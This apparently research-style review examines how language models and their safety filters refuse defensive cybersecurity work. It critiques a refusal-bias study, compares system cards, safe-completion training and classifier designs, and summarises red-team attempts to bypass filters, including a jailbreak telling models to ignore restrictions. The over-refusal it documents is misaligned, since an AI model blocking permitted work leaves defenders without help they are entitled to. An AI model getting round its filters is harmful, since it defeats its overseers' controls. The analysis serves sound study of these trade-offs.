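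The zero for log analysis may partly come from how the team sorted the prompts. It checked each prompt for keywords one category at a time, starting with malware and ending with log analysis, and used the first category that matched. A request to search logs for signs of a breach would have counted as incident response. The log analysis category was left with only the prompts that didn't mention malware, breaches, passwords or firewalls, which are the least likely to trigger a refusal.

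We also don't know how much the refusals hurt the students. The researchers describe a plan to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but report no result. They argue that refusals would hurt autonomous agents more, because agents can't rephrase a request and try again, but they didn't test any agents.

### Problems with the refusal count

The team describes three kinds of refusal: a flat no, a no with an explanation or deflection, and "degraded assistance", meaning generic advice without usable detail. It says the 12.2% includes all three, but in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, lead author Campbell (2026) calls the 12.2% outright refusals and says counting degraded answers would raise the figure. The team found refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help", and nothing on its published list would catch a merely vague answer. Campbell's description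 therefore seems closer to what the team measured.

The list also includes "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which appear in good answers too. A model analysing a suspicious file may well call it potentially malicious, and good hardening advice might tell a student to close a port that could be used for remote access. The search would count both answers as refusals, so the refusal rates for the tasks at the top of the table may be too high.

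Three of the researchers checked the method by labelling 200 responses themselves. The search flagged 100 of these as refusals and the researchers flagged 70, with the two agreeing on 160 of the 200 responses. It follows that 35 of the 100 responses the search flagged weren't refusals, and that it missed 5 refusals.

The team concludes that its rates are upper bounds, but that isn't clear. The paper calls the 200 responses a random sample, yet the search flagged half of them and only 12.2% of the full dataset. Perhaps the team picked 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses. In that case 65% of flagged responses and 5% of unflagged ones were real refusals, and the corrected overall rate is

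0.122 × 0.65 + 0.878 × 0.05 ≈ 0.123

The false alarms and the missed refusals would nearly cancel out, but the rates for individual tasks could still be badly wrong if the false alarms were concentrated in a few tasks.

### Attack vocabulary

The team searched the prompts for eleven attack terms, including "exploit", "payload", "shell", "bypass" and "dump". The models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained at least one of them and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72. These rates imply that about 118 conversations contained an attack term and that 36 of them ended in refusal. If the same prompts went to all three models, fewer than 118 distinct prompts contained an attack term.

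The difference is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that the words caused the refusals. The paper describes the prompts without attack terms as "semantically equivalent", but they are all the other prompts in the dataset. A student who writes "payload" is probably asking about an attack, while one who needs the syntax for a firewall rule has no reason to use the word, so the models may have been reacting to the task rather than the words. Some of the terms are also routine in system administration, where people dump databases and write shell scripts.

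A researcher could separate the two explanations by keeping the task the same and changing only the words, for example by asking a model to "export" a table of users instead of "dump" it. In the paper's appendix, the team says it rewrote refused prompts to remove attack terms. But in the instructions printed there, the team told the rewriting model to keep those terms and remove statements of authorisation, and the only results from the rewritten prompts concern authorisation. The study therefore did not test whether vocabulary causes refusals.

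The eleven terms can't explain most of the refusals anyway. Of the 291 refusals, about 255 were of prompts that contained none of them.

### Predicting refusals from the text

The team also trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse, and scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A classifier that used only the presence of attack terms or authorisation wording scored 0.572. Another scored 0.827 using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar texts.

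The team concludes that models refuse prompts because their meaning is close to harmful content, rather than because they contain certain keywords. The result rules out an explanation based only on the eleven terms and the authorisation wording, but it is weaker evidence against keyword matching in general. The score is low partly because the terms are rare. Even if the models had refused all 118 prompts with an attack term, and as many of the other prompts as they actually did, predicting refusal from the presence of a term would have given an AUC of only about 0.66.

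Embeddings capture vocabulary as well as meaning. If a model refused every prompt that mentioned ransomware or keyloggers, embeddings would probably predict that quite well. A fairer comparison would give one classifier all the words in each prompt, without their order, and measure how much adding embeddings improves its predictions. In a post, Campbell still attributes refusals to "surface-level lexical cues", so the lead author hasn't settled on one explanation.

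Refusals clustered among similar prompts, but similar prompts still often got different results. For each prompt, the team looked at the ten others with the closest embeddings. The models had refused 32.7% of the neighbours of refused prompts, compared with 12.3% of the neighbours of answered ones.

### Stated authorisation

The study claims that telling a model the work is authorised makes it more likely to refuse. The models refused 21.8% of prompts with authorisation wording and 11.6% of those without it. The team suggests that a justification may signal that a request is sensitive, or that models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, because attackers use them there.

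This comparison has the same weakness as the vocabulary comparison. People are more likely to explain themselves when they know a request sounds bad, so the requests that claimed authorisation may have been riskier to begin with. The search for authorisation wording was also very broad. It included "blue team" (the defending side in an exercise), "authorized", "our network", "competition" and "defender", so a question about Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program, would count as a claim of authorisation.

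The refusal rate was 50.0% for prompts with both an attack term and authorisation wording, compared with 28.7% for prompts with attack terms alone. But judging from the published rates, only about ten prompts had both, so the 50.0% represents about five refusals. The 21-point difference has a standard error of about 16 points and could easily be due to chance.

The rewriting experiment is the closest the study comes to a causal test. The team had a language model remove the authorisation wording from refused prompts while keeping the technical request, then tried them again. The refusal rate for this group of prompts fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The group probably contained 110 to 140 prompts, so only about ten went from refused to answered.

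The team reports no control in which it resent the original prompts unchanged. Models' answers vary between attempts, and the models had just refused every prompt in this test, so the refusal rate could only fall or stay the same. If a model refuses a certain kind of prompt 60% of the time, resending the refused prompts unchanged will get answers to about 40% of them. Refusals in the experiment fell by 37%, so this variation alone could explain the drop. To rule that out, the team would have needed to resend the originals and to rewrite some prompts that the models had answered.

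The rewriting also changed other things. Llama 3.3 refused the original request for a password sprayer but answered the rewritten one. In the rewritten request, the tool was still for a cybersecurity challenge, but training "our cyber athletes" had become enhancing "our skills". It's hard to tell which change, if any, made the difference.

### Does authorisation still backfire in newer models?

Stating a professional role makes some models refuse more often. The best-controlled evidence comes from law rather than security. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 1,000 benign English prompts that sound harmful. They sent each prompt alone and again after a sentence saying the user was a defence lawyer or worked for a national supreme court. They set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness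 that complicates the rewriting experiment.

Both statements significantly increased refusals in Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus, but not in Qwen 3, which refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts to begin with. The results on real text were less consistent. On paragraphs from Swiss criminal judgments, the supreme-court statement raised Llama 3.1's refusal rate in English from 18.8% to 69.0%, while Gemma 4 refused almost nothing with or without the statement.

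The team also tried a jailbreak that told the models to ignore their usual restrictions. Gemma 4 and Apertus refused more often after the polite legal statements than after the jailbreak. This counts against the idea that models simply misclassify claims of authority as jailbreaks, although a jailbreak also pushes a model to comply, which may partly offset the refusals it triggers.

In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models on 50 software vulnerabilities. They asked each model to analyse each flaw, demonstrate it and build a working exploit. They repeated the requests with four introductions, in which the user claimed to be a student with a lab assignment, a member of the software's security team, a penetration tester with written authorisation, or a researcher running a benchmark.

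Adding an introduction hardly changed the responses of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Every introduction made Claude Opus 5.5 less helpful. It helped with 39 of the 73 lower-risk requests without an introduction and 27 to 37 with one. GPT-5.6 Terra refused less often with an introduction. It refused 42 of the 77 higher-risk requests without one and 16 to 39 with one. The student's introduction had the largest effect on both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

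Saebo and colleagues ran each test only once, so the smallest of these changes may be noise. They also ran the models as agents, and in their main tests the providers' filters produced nearly all the commercial models' refusals. The introductions may therefore have affected the filters more than the models. Still, the results don't support a general rule that stating authorisation backfires.

Admitting to a bad purpose has a more predictable effect. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* describes a request to search cloud storage for files with names like "password", download them and delete the access logs. Three leading models refused it after an openly malicious introduction and complied after a different one. It makes some sense for a model to give more weight to an admission than to a claim of permission, which anyone can make. Jones,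 Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, quote Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, refusing a request because it couldn't verify the user's authorisation.

### Vocabulary and content in newer models

Recent evidence on vocabulary is more limited, but one small experiment suggests that content matters more than wording. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude models had to make deliberately scrambled code readable again. Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 both refused in all three of their runs when the code included readable functions that worked like malware. Opus 4.6 never refused in five runs when the code had misleading names but no malware. But the study also found that security-framed prompts could cause refusals without malware, so wording apparently still had some effect.

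Chat models now seem to refuse few clearly harmless security requests. In *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), eight models complied almost uniformly with 50 such requests and differed mainly on borderline ones. Real defensive work can easily be borderline. According to Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, when the model-hosting company Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its own systems in July 2026, its main cloud model refused a forensic request, and the company switched to an open model to finish the analysis.

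## How much security work do current commercial models and their filters block?

Current Claude models refuse very few legitimate requests when Anthropic tests them without filters. The filters that run alongside the models block much more, some of it on purpose and some by mistake. In one run of a benchmark that wasn't about security, filters flagged 5% of the calls to Claude Opus 5 and 42% of the calls to Claude Fable 5.

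### Refusals by the models themselves

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, compares five recent models. One test uses benign requests on sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Another gives the models 61 malicious requests in Claude Code, such as writing malware, and 61 dual-use or benign ones, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran each of these coding requests ten times. Both tests exclude the filters. All figures are percentages.

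| Model | Benign requests refused (API) | Benign requests refused (Claude.ai) | Malicious Claude Code requests refused | Dual-use and benign Claude Code requests helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 89.42 | 99.82 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 1.54 | 92.37 | 91.55 |
| Fable 5 | 0.01 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Mythos 5 | 0.03 | – | 90.25 | 99.64 |
| Opus 5 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 89.00 | 99.82 |

Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to approved organisations. Fable 5 is for general use and has stricter filters.

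The first test is a poor measure of false refusals in security because it averages over 16 areas. If the areas were equally large and all of Opus 5's refusals through the API were about cybersecurity, its refusal rate there would be 16 × 0.09%, or about 1.4%. That would still be low, but refusals do cluster in certain areas. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a review of an earlier system card, Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. The requests it refused were mostly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Anthropic has since updated the test, so the 0.23% isn't directly comparable with the table.

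Refusal rates are higher on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, than through the API. Claude.ai's system prompt adds safety instructions, but this may not explain the whole difference, because Opus 5 always reasons before answering on Claude.ai, while its API figure averages runs with and without reasoning.

The Claude Code test is closer to real security work. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 failed to help in about one of 610 legitimate runs, while Sonnet 5 failed in about 50. Because Anthropic ran every prompt ten times, those 50 failures may come from very few prompts. If Sonnet 5 had refused the same five prompts every time and helped with the other 56, it would have scored 91.8%.

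In Sonnet 5's system card, Anthropic reports that the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. The Opus models balanced the two better. Opus 5 refused malicious requests 3.4 percentage points less often than Sonnet 5 but helped with legitimate ones 8.3 points more often. All four models in this test still failed to refuse between 8% and 11% of the malicious requests, which helps explain why Anthropic doesn't rely on the models alone.

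### What the filters are meant to block

Anthropic's cyber filter for Opus 5 works in two stages. A probe first checks all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. When the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model examines it, and the two results together determine whether the filter blocks it. Anthropic trained the filter on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks that automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because these can enable large-scale abuse.

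In a post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic divides security work into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, writing or debugging malware, evading antivirus software, covert channels | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, bug bounties, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
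| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign use | Secure coding, configuring firewalls, log analysis, incident response, malware reverse engineering | Allow, though some blocks occur by mistake |

The benign category includes malware analysis and much of system hardening, the two tasks that older models refused most often in *Defensive Refusal Bias*. But some of the boundaries would be hard to apply. For example, working out what malware does is benign, but debugging it is prohibited. An analyst who needs to repair a damaged sample to run it in an isolated test machine could easily be doing prohibited work.

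Penetration testing is a different problem because Anthropic blocks it intentionally. When the filter refuses an authorised tester, that is a false refusal, since the request is legitimate, but the filter is working as designed. A more accurate classifier wouldn't prevent these refusals unless it also had information about who was asking. Anthropic therefore lifts some blocks for users it has verified.

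Many of the other blocks come from what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company sets the filter to pass only requests that look very clearly safe, knowing that this will stop some benign work. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

A wider margin can be expensive for defenders because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 security conversations are harmful. With a narrow margin, the filter catches 90 of them and also blocks 1% of the benign conversations, which is 99. With a wide margin, it catches 97 but blocks 8% of the benign ones, which is 792. The company has stopped seven more harmful conversations by blocking 693 more legitimate ones. (These numbers are invented, but any filter with a movable threshold has this kind of trade-off.)

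Opus 5 has nearly the same filter as Fable 5. The main difference is that Opus 5 lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, the code programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies often distribute software. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often have only the binary. In Anthropic's tests on sampled traffic, Opus 5 blocked far less defensive vulnerability discovery than Fable 5, but only slightly less work on binaries. It also blocked significantly less defensive coding, such as patching known flaws.

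The distinction between source code and binaries is sensible but imperfect. Many widely used programs are open source, so attackers can read their code, but a hospital's security team may have only the binary for a medical device it wants to check. Anthropic blocks searches for flaws in binaries, though it acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to do them.

### What happens to a blocked request

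A blocked request often gets a weaker answer rather than none. When Fable 5's filter flags a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says in Fable 5's system card that this is why the model performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Anthropic used the same fallback for Opus 5 in its benchmark run.

How much the user loses depends on the task. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests ordinary software engineering, Fable 5 scored 80.0 and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2, so a developer whose request for secure code goes to Opus 4.8, the older model, would probably still get decent help. The gap is much larger in exploit development. With filters off, Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit for Firefox flaws in 88.4% of 250 trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

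Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, are the clearest example of a filter being separate from the model. They have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. If Fable 5.1 fails at a security task that Mythos 5.1 completes, and the difference isn't due to chance variation between runs, then the safeguards blocked an ability the model still has.

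Evaluators can easily miss the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes outside tests of Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long agent tasks. The evaluators reported that the model refused about 35% of the tasks. It switched to Opus 4.8 partway through, and the system recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the response. An evaluator who didn't check the log would credit Fable 5 with work by both models.

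### The 5% and 42% counts

The most specific published block counts come from Anthropic's own runs of FrontierBench v0.1, a set of 74 difficult command-line tasks. The tasks emphasise science and engineering, including computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs. The table gives the results.

| Model | Score (%) | Calls flagged | Trials affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 44.4 | 5% | 4% |
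| Fable 5 | 33.7 | 42% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 18.7 | – | – |

These percentages aren't false refusal rates for security work. The tasks aren't mainly about security, and Anthropic counted flags from its safety classifiers in general, including its biology filters, so many of the flags could come from the computational biology tasks.

The flags were also concentrated in certain trials. If the filter had flagged 5% of Opus 5's calls at random, a trial with 20 calls would have had a 64% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.95^20). Only 4% of its trials had any, so a few tasks set off the filter repeatedly. One likely reason is that an agent normally resends its earlier work with each new call, including whatever triggered the filter before. A security professional whose whole job resembles the flagged tasks would have a much larger share of calls flagged than the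 average suggests.

The counts also make the scores harder to compare, because Opus 4.8 did part of the work in about a quarter of Fable 5's trials and scored only 18.7% on its own. Some of Opus 5's lead of nearly 11 points over Fable 5 may therefore come from its looser filter. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the system card, thezvi puts the reduction in filter triggers at 85%. The share of affected trials fell by about the same proportion, from 26% to 4%, though that could be a coincidence.

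The zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, may only mean that OpenAI's filters are less sensitive to biology, or that they recognised these tasks as harmless. Another model in the same family, GPT-5.6 Terra, refused over half of the higher-risk requests in *CyberDualEval* when they came without an introduction, so OpenAI doesn't allow all security work.

Results on simple questions are just as uneven. Vals AI, which evaluates models, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. But Fable 5 answered all 15 computer security questions in a small self-published test by seconds0, which used 120 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. The filter blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, while Opus 4.8 answered every question.

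With no blocks in 15 questions, the true block rate for this kind of question could be as high as about 18%, but it can't plausibly be near 100%. The MMLU questions test textbook knowledge, which Anthropic lists as benign, so the Vals AI questions may have been closer to the work the filter is designed to block. The Vals AI figure also combines two subjects.

Anthropic gave a much lower overall figure, saying that Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to the security publication CSO. This figure covers all users, most of whom do no security work. If only 2% of sessions involved security, the filter could block all of them and the overall rate could still be under 5%.

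### What practitioners report

Some defenders say Fable 5's filter stopped work Anthropic classes as benign. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO the system rerouted his routine incident response, detection and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8 during his first tests. Franceschi-Bicchierai's June 2026 TechCrunch article, *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, quoted a researcher who complained that "even asking for a code review" set off the filter. In the same article, Matt Suiche, a security veteran, said the system treated requests for secure code as security work and downgraded them.

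Suiche thought the filter was reacting to keywords. Anthropic describes a trained probe and a language model, and seconds0's 15 computer security questions would surely have set off a simple keyword filter. But a trained classifier can learn to associate security vocabulary with harm, so he may be right that security terms trigger the filter, even if it doesn't use a word list.

In July, Blasting News' *IA e cybersecurity* (2026) reported the views of four offensive security researchers. One anonymous researcher found the models almost unusable for offensive research without verified access. Paolo Stagno of CrowdFense preferred open models he could run locally. Chris Thompson, head of RemoteThreat, said the restrictions were inconsistent and could change from day to day. Giuseppe Cali had no trouble, because he used AI only for the early stages of reverse engineering and not to find bugs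 or build exploits.

These accounts fit Anthropic's categories quite well. Cali's work is mostly permitted. Automated bug finding and exploit development are largely in the high-risk category, so the anonymous researcher's complaint is evidence that the policy is strict, not that the filter makes mistakes. The reports from Lee and Suiche are better evidence of mistakes, since incident response and secure coding are on Anthropic's benign list. Thompson's complaint is also plausible, because Anthropic says its classifiers may change in response to feedback. Such changes can also quickly make any measured block rate out of date.

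We can't estimate how often blocks happen from these accounts. People who run into a filter are more likely to talk to a reporter than people who don't, and anecdotes leave out the requests that went through. Several of the accounts also date from the first weeks after Fable 5's release, before Anthropic loosened the filters on its later models.

Hugging Face's cloud model reportedly refused a forensic request in July, which would be a more serious case because the request involved a real attack. rokosbas's *The Guardrails Catch The Wrong Hands* treats the incident as a test of whether restricted AI still reaches the people who need it. This account and the one from Cisco Talos are both second-hand, and Cisco sells security products, so we should be cautious about drawing conclusions from them.

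Such a refusal could happen because a forensic request can contain the same text as an attack. Evidence from a break-in may include the intruder's commands and malicious code. To learn from this case, we'd need to know the exact request and whether the model or a filter refused it. Talos advises organisations to track how often their models refuse and to plan for refusals, which seems sensible whatever happened at Hugging Face.

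### Why developers accept these blocks

Anthropic blocks high-risk work mainly because a filter can't detect whether the user has permission to do it. It blocks prohibited work because, it argues, the help is far more useful to attackers than to defenders. The company admits that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, including evading security software, but blocks them because they are common in real attacks and can do a lot of harm.

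The models' abilities make this concern reasonable. With filters off, Opus 5 wrote working Firefox exploits in 52.4% of trials. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that an early version of the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in eight of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, and the model started with access to the network, so the task was easier than most real attacks.

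Political pressure may also have contributed. According to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*, the US government placed export controls on Mythos and Fable in June, at least partly because of a report that users could bypass their safeguards. Fable 5 returned to public use on 1 July. A company in that position has a strong reason to accept some false refusals rather than risk another bypass.

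The filters seem hard to get around. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 100 hours attacking Opus 5's safeguards and completed one of the harmful tasks it had been given, with a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work on other tasks. A second company, 10a Labs, completed none in about 16 hours. Gray Swan's automated attacker also failed, with 150 attempts per task. These tests show that the filters stop people from using this model for attacks, but not how many attacks that prevents, because an attacker can use something else.

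Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that the restrictions mostly hurt defenders, who outnumber attackers and can fix flaws before release. He says that open models are only a few months behind closed ones and that attackers can strip out the open models' safety tuning. He also thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on a closed service where dedicated teams monitor and block them. He would make cyber abilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

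Part of this disagreement is about how far ahead the closed models are. Anthropic already accepts that restricting an ability makes less sense once that ability is common, since it treats finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find Log4Shell then would have been severe, but today it would not help an attacker, because every scanner detects the flaw. If Saxe's estimate of a few months is right, many of the current blocks should soon stop being useful.

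The other disagreement is about whether monitoring is enough. Saxe points out that AI tools for deceiving people have been available for years without transforming attackers' operations. This history is weak evidence about exploit development, where the newest models have improved far more suddenly. Monitoring may also catch an attacker only after the model has written a working exploit, which the attacker still has after the account is closed. His argument is stronger for incident response and secure coding, which help attackers little and which Anthropic itself wants to allow.

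Anthropic has moved partly toward his position. Fable 5.1 lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, as Opus 5 does, and its filter makes fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch. But Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model is more capable, and the filter still triggers more often than Opus 5's.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes how the company reorganised its scheme for verified users in October 2026. People don't need approval to review code, patch known issues or sort through security alerts. But the lowest level of approved access covers incident response and malware analysis, which the earlier post had listed as benign work that the filters weren't supposed to block. Anthropic warns that approved users may still see refusals and filter blocks on work they are allowed to do.

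## Are high-level answers to dual-use security questions useful to defenders?

High-level answers are usually more useful than refusals, but nobody seems to have tested whether they let working defenders finish a task. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained models to give high-level answers when a full answer could help an attacker. In the company's tests, reviewers found these models more helpful than ones trained to refuse. But OpenAI doesn't describe the reviewers as security specialists, and it published no separate results for cybersecurity.

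### How safe-completion training works

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's safe-completion training, which judges the model's answer. Earlier training instead taught a model to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. The paper shows the weakness of that approach with two prompts that ask for the same details of a circuit for igniting a pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's o3, which was trained the earlier way, answered one in full and flatly refused the more bluntly worded one.

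The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. The developers add the relevant safety policy to a prompt, tell a reasoning model to consult it before answering, and record the model's reasoning and answer. They use a second model, which can also read the policy, to filter out unsafe answers. They then train the model on the original prompt, without the policy, paired with the recorded reasoning and answer, so it learns to reason about the policy without seeing it in the prompt.

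OpenAI trained o1 and o3 in much the same way, but those models learned only to comply or refuse. The new training adds a middle option, so the model can answer directly, give high-level guidance without operational detail, or decline with a short reason and a safer suggestion.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. One reward model scores how helpful the final answer is (h) and another scores how well it follows the safety policy (s), both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

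r = h × s

The score s depends on how severe a violation is. It is 1 for an answer with no violation, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline or minor one. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering good alternatives and a clear explanation.

Suppose a user asks how a published flaw in a web server is triggered. The scores below are invented:

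| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full working exploit | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Short script that only crashes a test server | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Explanation of the flaw, with detection and patching advice | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The explanation scores highest, and the refusal scores barely higher than the exploit. The formula also limits how much detail the model should add. If a specific command would raise the explanation's helpfulness from 0.7 to 0.8, training favours including it only if the safety score stays above 0.875 (0.7/0.8).

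These results depend on the policy. If it allowed crash scripts, the script would be the best answer. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour for this training. The main question is now whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not instructions. If the user states a harmful purpose, the model should refuse even information that the policy would otherwise allow. The reward models receive only the prompt and the answer, so they can't check who is asking.

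### Results by intent

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, sampling four answers to each. In a controlled experiment, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, two models that differ in many other ways. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by apparent intent, graded each answer as safe or unsafe, and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. The table shows how the safe-completion model differed from the refusal-trained one.

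| Intent | Safety, controlled | Helpfulness, controlled | Safety, GPT-5 against o3 | Helpfulness, GPT-5 against o3 | Unsafe answers, both comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Higher | Higher | Less severe |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | +9 percentage points | Higher | Less severe |
| Malicious | Similar | More than +1 point | +10 percentage points | Higher | Less severe, with fewer rated high |

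The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is less impressive than it looks, because a model could gain a point or more just by adding advice to its refusals. A bare refusal scores 1, general safety advice scores 2 and a concrete alternative scores 3.

On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were of moderate or high severity, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

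The team did not score cybersecurity prompts separately. It grouped them with other crimes and weapons in an "illicit" category, which makes up 67% of the prompts. In the controlled experiment, safety in this category improved on dual-use prompts and got slightly worse on malicious ones. Some legitimate security requests may be in the malicious group, since the team says that its intent classifier leans towards caution and that the intent of a request like "exploit this buffer overflow" is subjective.

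The team averaged helpfulness over safe answers only, so the scores also leave out any help defenders got from answers that broke the policy. Suppose a refusal-trained model gets ten ambiguous requests. It gives six full, safe answers that score 4 each, two refusals that score 1 each, and two full answers that break the policy. Its safety is 80% and its average helpfulness, over eight answers, is 3.25. A safe-completion model gives the same six full answers and responds to the other four requests with overviews that score 3 each. Safety rises to 100% and helpfulness to 3.6. The overviews help the two users who were refused before, but they are less useful to the two who had received full answers. If those two were penetration testers with a contract, the scores wouldn't show what they had lost.

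The human evaluation avoids this problem because reviewers compared the two models' answers whether or not they were safe. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, reviewers found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time, with the rest ties. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. When they compared GPT-5 with o3, they found GPT-5's answer more helpful 56% of the time and o3's 32% of the time, and rated 90% of GPT-5's answers and 85% of o3's safe. OpenAI chose reviewers with a strong record on knowledge work. They could probably recognise a clear and relevant answer, but they may not have noticed when a security answer lacked the detail a professional needs.

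### What OpenAI's later models answer

Even before GPT-5, OpenAI had trained a coding model, codex-1, to refuse some requests involving malware and to give only context or defensive content for others. Since GPT-5, the company has applied safe-completion training to cybersecurity in more detail. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) sets out three levels:

| Type of request | Examples | Intended response |
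|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Educational or legitimate security tasks that an attacker could misuse | Full answer |
| High-risk dual use | Complex exploitation techniques, vulnerability research by agents, large-scale scanning | Safe completion |
| Harmful actions | Working malware, credential theft or data theft on other people's systems | Refuse or de-escalate |

The card isn't entirely consistent, since it also says OpenAI trained the model to complete dual-use requests in general. The difference matters most for exploit work, where a defender could get either a working answer or an overview.

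A separate monitor can also block answers that follow the policy. On a deliberately difficult test set, only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were high-risk or harmful. OpenAI accepted the mistaken flags in order to catch more dangerous answers. The share of mistaken flags could be quite different in everyday use, because the test included many borderline cases.

The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, are tighter in at least one respect. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version reviews code for security and writes patches, but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the model refuses more dual-use work for users flagged as potentially high-risk.

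The card's main safety measure, the "safe completion rate", is the share of responses and actions that the safety policy doesn't prohibit, so a bare refusal would count as a safe completion. OpenAI measures unnecessary refusals separately and reports that Astra improved on both measures.

### What a high-level answer leaves out

The main objection to high-level answers is that defenders often need the details they leave out. Suppose an analyst is responding to the web-server flaw. She can learn from a high-level explanation how serious the flaw is and which update to install. But to confirm that the update works, she needs a request that triggers the flaw. To write a detection rule, she needs to know what an attack looks like in network traffic, in enough detail to distinguish it from ordinary requests. A rule based on "watch for unusually long headers" would probably either miss attacks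 or set off constant false alarms.

The answer may also leave out this detail without any note that it is missing. If she builds a test from an incomplete description and nothing happens, she could conclude that her server is safe when her test was wrong.

Refusal statistics usually miss this problem. Keyword searches don't flag an overview as a refusal, and some of the scoring methods described earlier count safe partial answers as help. Suppose a model gets 100 legitimate requests, answers 70 in full and refuses 30. After safe-completion training, it still answers 70 in full, but gives overviews for 25 and refuses 5. Its false refusal rate falls from 30% to 5%, even though it fully answers the same number of requests.

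When OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, it counts refusals and safe completions as successes so that it doesn't underestimate the model. In one biology test, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a safe completion on 30% of the questions, which OpenAI says explains an apparent dip in its score. This scoring doesn't show whether the responses are useful to defenders, because an analyst who gets such a response to a security question still doesn't have the answer.

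There is also some evidence that safety tuning makes models less helpful in cybersecurity itself. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2-Codex, reports a small drop in helpfulness on high-risk dual-use cyber requests and a minimal drop on benign ones. OpenAI says the next version, GPT-5.3-Codex, was more helpful with legitimate work than GPT-5.2 Thinking, though slightly less compliant with the policy.

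### Do high-level answers limit harm?

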